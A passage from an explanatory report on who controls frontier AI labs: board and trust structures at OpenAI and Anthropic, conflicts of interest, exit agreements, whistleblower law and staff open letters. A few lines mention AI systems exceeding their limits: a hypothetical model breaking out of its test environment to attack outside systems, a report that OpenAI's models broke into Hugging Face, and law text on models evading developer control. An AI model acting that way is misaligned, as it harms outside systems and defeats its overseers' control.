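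| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Elon Musk holding extra votes | SpaceX's board | SpaceX's board | Largely Musk |

### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit that had controlled the business became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

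The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, agreed on certain conditions not to oppose the change. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the Foundation, with authority to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see its safety information.

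OpenAI made these commitments to public officials, so it can't drop them as easily as an internal policy. But the officials could agree to change them. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a scholar who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes if its structure made a stock market listing difficult.

The Foundation's power over the company also depends on who sits on the two boards. When the agreement took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of the company, so to replace the company's board, nearly all of them would have had to remove themselves from it. The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 did not help meet that condition, because he joined both boards.

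Most of these directors joined after Sam Altman returned as chief executive in November 2023. Bret Taylor, the chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined under the deal that brought Altman back. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined in March 2024, when Altman regained his board seat. Paul Nakasone, Kolter and Adebayo Ogunlesi followed over the next ten months. Simo and Summers have since left.

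The exception is Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. He joined the board in 2018, before Altman became chief executive, and voted to remove him in 2023. By the measure used in research on co-opted boards, he was the only outside director in October 2025 who was not co-opted. He also sat on the Safety and Security Committee, so one of its four members had already shown he would act against Altman. The measure may overstate how co-opted Taylor and Summers were, because the directors who had dismissed Altman also had to agree to their appointment.

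### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats and owns a single special share that lets it elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the company's filing, trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them.

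*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported on 22 October that the terms of Anthropic's Trust were still undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic included the trust agreement in the exhibits to its public filing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but by October 2026 its appointees had filled a majority of seats for less than seven weeks. The Trust appointed its fourth director, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, in April 2026, and Jay Kreps, another of its four, resigned in May. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post based on the company's charter before its listing, found Kreps's seat still empty in October.

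With that seat empty, the Trust had appointed three of the six sitting directors: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The other three were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom preferred shareholders had elected. Under that charter, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's directors had tried to hold back a model and the other three had disagreed, Dario Amodei could have cast the deciding vote.

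A vote to dismiss him would have been different because of his conflict of interest. If he had left the meeting, the Trust's directors would have outnumbered his sister and Razavi by three to two. The trustees could also have restored their majority by filling the vacant seat, so the vacancy weakened the Trust but left its powers intact.

The founders' power comes from another special share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own. Lichtenberg writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that this share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The share pays no dividends, and issuing new shares does not dilute its voting power.

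The founders' ordinary shares make up roughly 10% of Anthropic, judging by the company's statement that 847 million shares are about 5% of it. Four of the seven founders can decide how the special share votes, so people who own about 6% of the company can control most shareholder decisions. The Amodei siblings need at least two other founders to agree with them.

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the special share's votes are cast in the same proportion as those of ordinary shareholders. For example, if three founders support a shareholder proposal, three oppose it and one is undecided, a 60% to 40% vote in favour among ordinary shareholders would pass it. A disagreement among the founders would therefore give power to the investors the arrangement is meant to restrain, so the founders have a strong reason to settle their differences in private.

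Rijo reports that two irrevocable agreements also let Dario Amodei cast the votes of two charities that own shares. He controls these votes himself, rather than the founders controlling them as a group. They would matter most in a deadlock, when the ordinary shares determine how the special share is voted.

### What could end these powers

The founders' special share disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. At least five founders would have to leave, so the share could last for decades. Once it disappears, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms make a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

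The Trust's own share has no expiry date. The charter examined by loops allowed the share to be converted into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent, but the trust agreement could contain other ways to end the Trust's power. Lawyers who helped design the Trust described one in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The lawyers, who called the Trust a "modest experiment", wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could act as a safeguard against the trustees, and that the majority required would grow as the company's technology became more powerful.

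Anthropic's listing gave employees other than the co-founders a special class of stock. It has no financial value but lets them vote on certain limited matters, including some protections in the company's structure. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders need the employees' support to overrule the Trust.

Employees who join a competitor lose this stock. They lose no money, but they do lose their vote. If a researcher leaves for another lab because she distrusts Anthropic's leaders, the leaders' critics have one vote fewer, while her satisfied colleagues keep theirs. This is close to Hirschman's worry that easy exit removes the people most likely to object.

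### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind has no separate board with power over its parent, Alphabet. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of the shareholder votes through shares with ten votes each, so together they could replace Alphabet's directors. Brin has also returned to work on Google's Gemini models, so he helps build systems overseen by a board that he and Page could replace.

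After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders negotiated for years over a legal structure that would have limited Google's control of DeepMind's most powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind has since relied on internal groups such as its AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg. Such a group may know a great deal about a model, but Legg works for the company whose release he might want to delay.

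Power at xAI is more concentrated. Musk held most of SpaceX's votes before it listed in June 2026, and its new share structure gave him shares with extra votes. The board can formally dismiss him as chief executive, but its members depend on his votes for their seats. xAI also dropped its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024.

A large parent company can be a stronger check on a lab than the lab's own board. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could stop a DeepMind release without asking any of DeepMind's founders, and Alphabet has other businesses to protect from a scandal. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and its lab, xAI, so SpaceX's oversight adds little.

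### Relatives, partners and friends

Daniela Amodei chairs the board that supervises her brother and sits on its nominating and governance committee. KSL reports that Nasdaq usually requires independent directors on such a committee, but that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls most board seats. The Trust's control is meant to make the board more independent of executives, but the resulting exemption allowed an executive to join the committee. Anthropic was not obliged to appoint her.

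These committees usually recommend new directors and decide who sits on the other committees. Her position could therefore affect who examines Anthropic's safety decisions, although the Trust makes its own choice of directors. Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the safety and risk committee. No public evidence shows that either sibling has used the relationship to weaken oversight. The relationship would matter most in a close vote on Dario Amodei's future, when a rule requiring relatives to leave the meeting could decide the result.

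Shivon Zilis sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to March 2023 while working for Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. She is also the mother of four of Musk's children. The first two were born in November 2021, but the public learned of them only in July 2022. She left the board as Musk was setting up xAI to compete with OpenAI.

Her position could have affected the confidentiality of OpenAI's plans and her judgment about Musk, who was first its donor and then its rival. The trial evidence that she carried information between him and OpenAI's leaders is not enough to show misuse, because some of those leaders knew she worked for him and also communicated with him through her. Recusal, in which a director stays out of a decision because of a conflict of interest, could have limited the risk, but it works only if the other directors know about the conflict.

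In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, the carmaker he runs, after finding that the directors who negotiated it had been too close to him. One of them, Antonio Gracias, had done business with Musk for two decades, went on holiday with his family and was also a longtime SpaceX director. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025, ruling that cancelling it had been the wrong remedy. The judge's findings show how friendship can weaken a board even when its members have formal authority to refuse.

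### Former colleagues, funders and evaluators

Anthropic's trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but no shares. Anthropic says that they serve one-year terms and that existing trustees choose their successors "in consultation with Anthropic". Executives therefore have some influence over who joins the Trust, but they can't simply dismiss a trustee who opposes them.

The rules do not stop a trustee from wanting a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Fidji Simo made a similar move at OpenAI, from director to head of its applications business under Altman. Leaving the oversight body ends the immediate conflict of interest, but a trustee or director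 who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid offending executives beforehand. Neither appointment is evidence that Cuéllar or Simo was lenient with the company they oversaw. A waiting period of a year or two between the roles would reduce the incentive to be lenient.

The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has a more distant connection to Anthropic's leaders. He was a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded. Their shared former employer might make Shah more willing to trust Karnofsky's assurances about safety, or more comfortable asking him awkward questions. The other current trustees have backgrounds further removed from Anthropic's leaders. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist.

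That distance makes personal loyalty less of a concern. But Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, and trustees without a background in AI safety may rely on Anthropic's staff to explain a dangerous test result.

Funders and AI lab staff had close personal ties before Anthropic existed. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky then led, gave OpenAI $30 million, and he joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. The disclosure let outsiders question whether the funder could judge OpenAI impartially, but it did not make Karnofsky more independent. He left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

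Christiano later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, and he now sits on OpenAI's boards. He also founded the research group whose evaluation team became METR, a nonprofit that tests models from both companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI too. These connections could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass former colleagues. They could also make Christiano a stronger check on Altman, because his reputation and friendships do not depend on Altman's approval.

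METR has said that it does not accept payment from labs for its evaluations, which limits its financial dependence on them. It still needs access to their models, which the labs can withdraw. There is no public evidence that METR has softened a finding to protect a former colleague.

### Why the founders want to rely on one another

Anthropic's filing calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The case for giving them so much power is that a mission needs defenders who know one another well and won't give way when the mission becomes expensive. If delaying a model halved the share price, investors at an ordinary company could replace the directors with people who would release it, but Anthropic's investors could not. The founders could also reassure the Trust's directors that holding back a model would not lead to a shareholder revolt.

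The special share also separates control from wealth. At many companies, founders who give away shares also lose votes, which discourages large donations. Anthropic's founders can give away most of their equity, as they have pledged, and still control the special share. They would then have less money at stake in a quick release, although the amount would still be huge.

Outside investors have not generally done badly from this kind of control. Lichtenberg cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Over their first three years on the market, shares in companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points, while shares in single-class companies trailed by 2.4. But founders of promising companies can demand more control, so the control may not have caused the better returns. Share prices also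 don't measure harm to the public.

Investors without votes can still have some influence. Google, whose own lab competes with Anthropic, holds mainly non-voting stock, but Rijo reports that it can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic would still have to find that money if it held back a profitable model, however much its founders trust one another.

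The same protection would apply if the founders made a dangerous decision together, and the power to overrule them would then rest mainly with the Trust's directors, who had been one short of a majority that October. The founders' long friendship could help them refuse an impatient investor, but it could also make each of them slower to believe the others were wrong.

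## Exit agreements, reporting channels and whistleblower law

A board can act on a danger only if someone tells it, and the people who see the danger first usually work for executives who may not welcome the news. Employers can use contracts to punish them for speaking, though company policies and laws can protect them.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Kelsey Piper, who revealed the terms in the news outlet Vox, reported that signers could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

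Under OpenAI's exit terms, the former employees with the most vested equity risked the most by criticizing the company, when they should have been among the people freest to do so. The secrecy of the terms also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed a contract not to voice them.

Piper's follow-up article for Vox (2024) traced the threat through several documents. A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity units. In return for the non-disparagement agreement, OpenAI offered only the equity they had already earned. The papers of the holding company that managed this equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero and to decide who took part in tender offers.

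In two cases that Piper reviewed, employees had only seven days to sign their exit agreements, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. When one former employee declined to sign and took legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead warned that he would be shut out of future tender offers. He would have kept the equity but might have waited years for a chance to sell it.

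Piper reports that most people gave in. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up about 85% of his family's wealth. By refusing, he kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still barred him from publishing its secrets.

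### The reversal and what it left open

Sam Altman apologised the day after Vox's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI told former employees on 23 May that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from those papers and released former staff from it, except where the clause was mutual.

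Piper found Altman's signature on the holding company's papers, dated April 2023, and Kwon's on a termination letter. Executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so the signatures do not prove what either man knew. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who was by then working for Anthropic, alleged in a court declaration that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew of the agreements, according to Fortune (2025). *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* recounts that the court refused the former employees' brief because it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions at that stage. The court did not rule on whether Markov's allegation was true.

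The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never cancelled any units, and some uncertainty remained after the company withdrew it. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee describes being released from the clause but still forbidden to mention that it had existed. That person had to ask human resources for permission to talk about it. Another former employee, quoted in the same discussion, later learned from legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, but few people with a week to decide would risk their savings on that.

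In July 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to act against OpenAI's agreements with employees. Their letter cited the SEC's rules against contracts that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. According to Whistleblower Network News, the complaint's central point was that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. This objection differs from Piper's, since a company may ask staff to protect its reputation in public but may not stop them from telling the regulator about a possible violation. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI whether it had removed the restrictive language and asked for copies of the new agreements.

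Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms, though employees had less money at stake. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in 2024 that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. An employee who refused such a severance agreement would lose the severance payment but keep the shares they had earned.

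McCandlish also said that people were free to reveal that they had signed, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Someone who replied disputed the word "unclear", saying they had seen agreements that explicitly forbade employees to mention the non-disparagement terms.

Under the terms the two companies announced in 2024, former staff may generally criticise them but must still protect confidential information. Mutual non-disparagement agreements can remain in force. Piper also urged OpenAI to promise never to exclude critics from share sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

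### Who receives a report

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) compared the labs' reporting policies that November. OpenAI provided a public policy, while Anthropic and xAI answered that theirs were private, so outsiders can examine OpenAI's channel more closely than the others. Anthropic does have an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its responsible scaling policy, according to McCandlish.

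Labs with their own reporting policies must still meet a legal minimum. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large developers of the most powerful models to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. The table compares that minimum with the 12 January version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

| | OpenAI's policy | Legal minimum under SB 53 |
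|---|---|---|
| Who receives a safety report | Any manager or team in normal work; the Compliance team if staff escalate | The company chooses |
| Can staff stay anonymous? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the board see it? | Its safety committee does if Compliance passes it on | Directors and officers do, at least once a quarter |
| What does the reporter hear back? | Notice when the review ends | An update every month |
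| Sharing with outside evaluators | Misconduct if unauthorised | No protection |

OpenAI's policy does not specify whom the head of Compliance answers to. OpenAI promises to check investigators for conflicts of interest and establish the facts when someone alleges misconduct, such as fraud or a deliberate breach of safety rules. But a concern that a model is too dangerous gets a review that OpenAI describes as "not considered a formal investigation". Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can then close the matter or refer it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

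This approach is reasonable because compliance staff cannot settle a technical dispute about a model, and some researchers may be unhappy even with a thoughtful decision. But the experts they consult may be close colleagues of the person who made the decision, and the policy describes no check for conflicts of interest among them. A report can therefore go through the proper channel without reaching anyone independent of the executives concerned.

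SB 53 makes directors more likely to see such a report, because the company must share these reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person, but this exception does not cover relatives. At Anthropic, a report accusing Dario Amodei of wrongdoing would still go to his sister Daniela, the company's president and a director. A report that only calls a release too dangerous may accuse nobody of wrongdoing, in which case the executive who approved the release would also receive it.

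Anonymous reporting protects employees less in a small team. If only three people ran a test, their manager can guess who complained about the result without looking at any data. OpenAI promises that it cannot access the data that would identify someone who uses its anonymous line. Its October 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made a report, but the main text of the 2026 version does not include that ban.

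OpenAI prohibits retaliation and defines it broadly enough to include isolating someone for raising a concern. Such promises may be hard to enforce in court. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that internal policies usually create no legal rights by themselves, because American companies generally keep the power to dismiss staff at will. It also cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator. If 95% of whistleblowers first reported internally, they would account for most retaliation cases even if their individual risk were lower.

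### What SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its whistleblower protections apply to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Of these, only companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates' revenue, must provide an anonymous reporting channel.

The strongest protections apply only to employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. An accountant or sales manager who comes across a dangerous test result is probably not covered, and neither is a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed the group. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees, but only when they report legal violations.

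Covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law if they have reasonable cause to believe it is specific and substantial and comes from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

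Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, regardless of how many people could be harmed. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if a lab skips a test it promised in its framework, an employee can report this without showing that anyone might have died.

If the company punishes someone for a protected report, that person can sue but must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A successful plaintiff may recover legal fees. While the case is pending, a judge can temporarily block a dismissal and must consider its chilling effect on other staff. For someone with unvested shares, keeping the job for a few more months could be worth more than winning damages years later.

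In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticised the law but credited it with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymised summary of the reports the office has reviewed, which should give a first indication of whether staff use the law.

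### New York, Congress and Europe

Most whistleblower laws in American states protect only reports of legal violations, as Sayidali and colleagues note. New York's labour law also protects someone who tells a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike SB 53, it does not require that the danger threaten 50 people, so it may protect a New York employee who reports a smaller one.

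Congress has considered a similar standard for AI companies nationwide. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide almost the same protections and extend them to contractors. In August, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that Congress had not yet passed either proposal.

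Federal action could also remove protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years. If the bill covered SB 53, California's whistleblowers could lose rights unless Congress replaced them with equivalent ones.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group of people. OpenAI's policy for its European staff lists job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and former employees among those protected. Under the EU's AI Act, the directive applies to reports that the act has been breached. The directive covers breaches of EU law, not danger in general, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger could itself be a breach. Irish law also protects reports of actions that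 endanger health or safety.

Europeans who go public, including to the media or civil society groups, may be protected if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, if they have reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report. SB 53 has no comparable provision.

The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives staff no legal protection. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026). One of the accord's four commitments is for each company to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. A company can keep that commitment and still decide which of its employees may speak to the evaluator.

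### A warning to an outside evaluator

Suppose a safety researcher at a large California lab runs 200 tests on an unreleased model. In three of them, the model breaks out of its test environment and tries to attack outside systems. She believes its release could lead to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. Her manager thinks the tests were faulty. The lab has followed its published framework and broken no law. She sends her results without permission to an outside evaluator studying the model, and she does not contact a regulator.

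SB 53 covers her because her job is to assess this kind of risk. She also has reasonable cause to believe in a danger of the kind and size the law specifies, and she does not have to be right. If she expected only $300 million in damage and no serious injuries, this part of the law would not apply.

SB 53 protected the employee once she told her manager, because it covers reports to anyone with authority over her. It would also have covered a report to the state attorney general or a federal authority, even though the lab had broken no law. It does not cover her message to the evaluator, because evaluators are not on its list of permitted recipients. Altman has endorsed giving evaluators "employee-like access", but that would not make them employees with authority to investigate under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law does not cover the message either, because she has no legal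 violation to report.

The table shows how SB 53 would treat her in this case and in some variations.

| Whom she tells | Catastrophic danger, no law broken | Smaller danger, no law broken | Lab breaks its published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Attorney general or federal authority | Protected | Not protected | Protected |
| Outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
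| Journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The lab could therefore dismiss her for sending the results without permission. If she had also reported the danger to the attorney general before her dismissal, the outcome would be harder to predict. She could argue that the lab dismissed her for the protected report. The lab would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for the message to the evaluator even if she had not made the report. A clear confidentiality rule that it had enforced against other people would help it prove this.

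If briefing evaluators were part of her job, the message might not break any rule, but she and the lab could disagree about how much she could share. OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 disagree about this kind of boundary. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty members of Congress responded by asking Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

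One reason to leave evaluators off the list is that test results may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker, and a lab cannot protect these if every employee may decide which outsiders to trust. However, the evaluator in this example could repeat the tests and find out whether her manager was right, while the attorney general may have no staff who can do that. SB 53 allows the attorney general to pass her report to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, but gives none of them the power to stop the release.

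### Costs that a court cannot remove

Whistleblower laws mainly reduce the chance of dismissal and the losses that follow it. That could be enough to persuade the researcher in the earlier example, whose $3 million of equity was about to vest, to speak up. If the law halved her 10% chance of dismissal, her expected cost would fall from $400,000 to $225,000, less than the $300,000 that speaking up was worth to her.

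In that calculation, the social cost of speaking up was only $50,000. Suppose instead that her closest friend leads the team whose release she wants to delay, and that she would give up $350,000 to keep the friendship. She would then stay quiet even if the law removed any chance of her being dismissed.

Other harms to a whistleblower are difficult to prove. Colleagues may stop asking for her opinion, or a manager may give the most interesting project to someone else. A rival lab may decide that she would be difficult to work with and not return her call. OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers some of this behaviour, but its policy exempts "honest feedback or performance management", and a court would struggle to tell a fair judgment of her work from a grudge. Even if a judge orders the lab to keep employing her, her teammates may not confide in her the next time a test goes wrong.

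## Employee open letters: who signs and against whom

A researcher who reports a danger alone stands out from her colleagues, even if the law protects her. In an open letter she can be one of hundreds, and outsiders can count the names. The table compares three letters from staff at AI labs with the one that helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI in November 2023.

| | OpenAI staff letter | "Right to warn" | "We Will Not Be Divided" | "Pacing the Frontier" |
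|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2023 | June 2024 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Demand | OpenAI's board should take Altman back | AI companies should let staff warn about dangers | Google and OpenAI should refuse two military uses of AI | The US government should help build ways to slow AI development |
| Signatures | At least 725 | 13 | Over 450 in the first days, later almost 1,000 | 1,134 on the first day, later 1,324 |
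| Share of staff | 94% | Under 1% of OpenAI's | About 0.5% of both companies' | 9.8% of Anthropic's, 3.3% of OpenAI's, 1.9% of Google's |
| Anonymous | No figure reported | 6 of 13 | About half of the first 450 | 267 of the first 1,134 |
| Executives signed | Yes | No | None reported | Yes |
| What followed | Altman returned | California required anonymous reporting channels from 2026 | Both companies made military deals, and OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its own | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

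### What the signers wanted

Eleven of the 13 people who signed the "right to warn" letter were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI's risks, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement clauses, set up anonymous reporting channels and tolerate public disclosure if those channels failed. Platformer noted that they gave few details of the dangers, though their confidentiality agreements limited what they could disclose.

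*Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported the letter on 4 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most former staff from their promises not to criticise it. Only five signers still worked at a lab. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name.

The February 2026 letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", came while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models. The signers urged Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the organisers worked for neither company and that all the signers were verified employees.

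The organisers also wanted staff to learn how many others agreed. According to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, officials were trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". In the threshold model, people need this information if they will act only when enough others do.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask any lab to slow down. They were particularly worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

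### Counting "Pacing the Frontier"

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signers on the first day, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. The percentages in the table come from the AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. On the evening of 28 July, Trask counted 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. He divided each figure by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn.

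LinkedIn is an unreliable source for staff numbers because people forget to update their profiles. Trask used its count of 5,567 for Anthropic, but the company had only about 5,300 employees when it went public in November, and probably fewer in July. The true share of employees who signed was therefore probably above 10%.

The figure for Google is much less reliable. Trask divided the number of Google signers by 10,219, which may be roughly right for Google DeepMind's staff but is far too low for the whole company. Google's parent, Alphabet, employed nearly 200,000 people, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signers included staff from other parts of Google, such as a security officer at Google Cloud. Dividing by all of Alphabet's staff lowers Google's share from 1.9% to 0.1%. Nobody has published how many of the signers worked at DeepMind.

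Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions of the company in signers' comments. None of these errors is large enough to change the main result, that Anthropic staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI staff.

Anonymity is easier to measure. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the full public list from the first day, with an employer for every entry, including the anonymous ones. Counting those entries gives the following shares.

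| Employer | Signatures | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Total | 1,134 | 267 | 24% |

An anonymous signature is weak evidence that someone fears their own leaders. Dario Amodei signed the letter, so the 128 anonymous signers at Anthropic had little reason to fear him for agreeing with it. They may have wanted to avoid online abuse, reporters or trouble with a future employer. Altman's name was not on the saved list, yet OpenAI staff were less likely than Anthropic staff to hide their names.

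The names on the list also include a few pseudonyms. One well-known OpenAI employee, who appears only as "Roon", said they had given their real name but the organisers preferred the pseudonym.

### Signing with the boss

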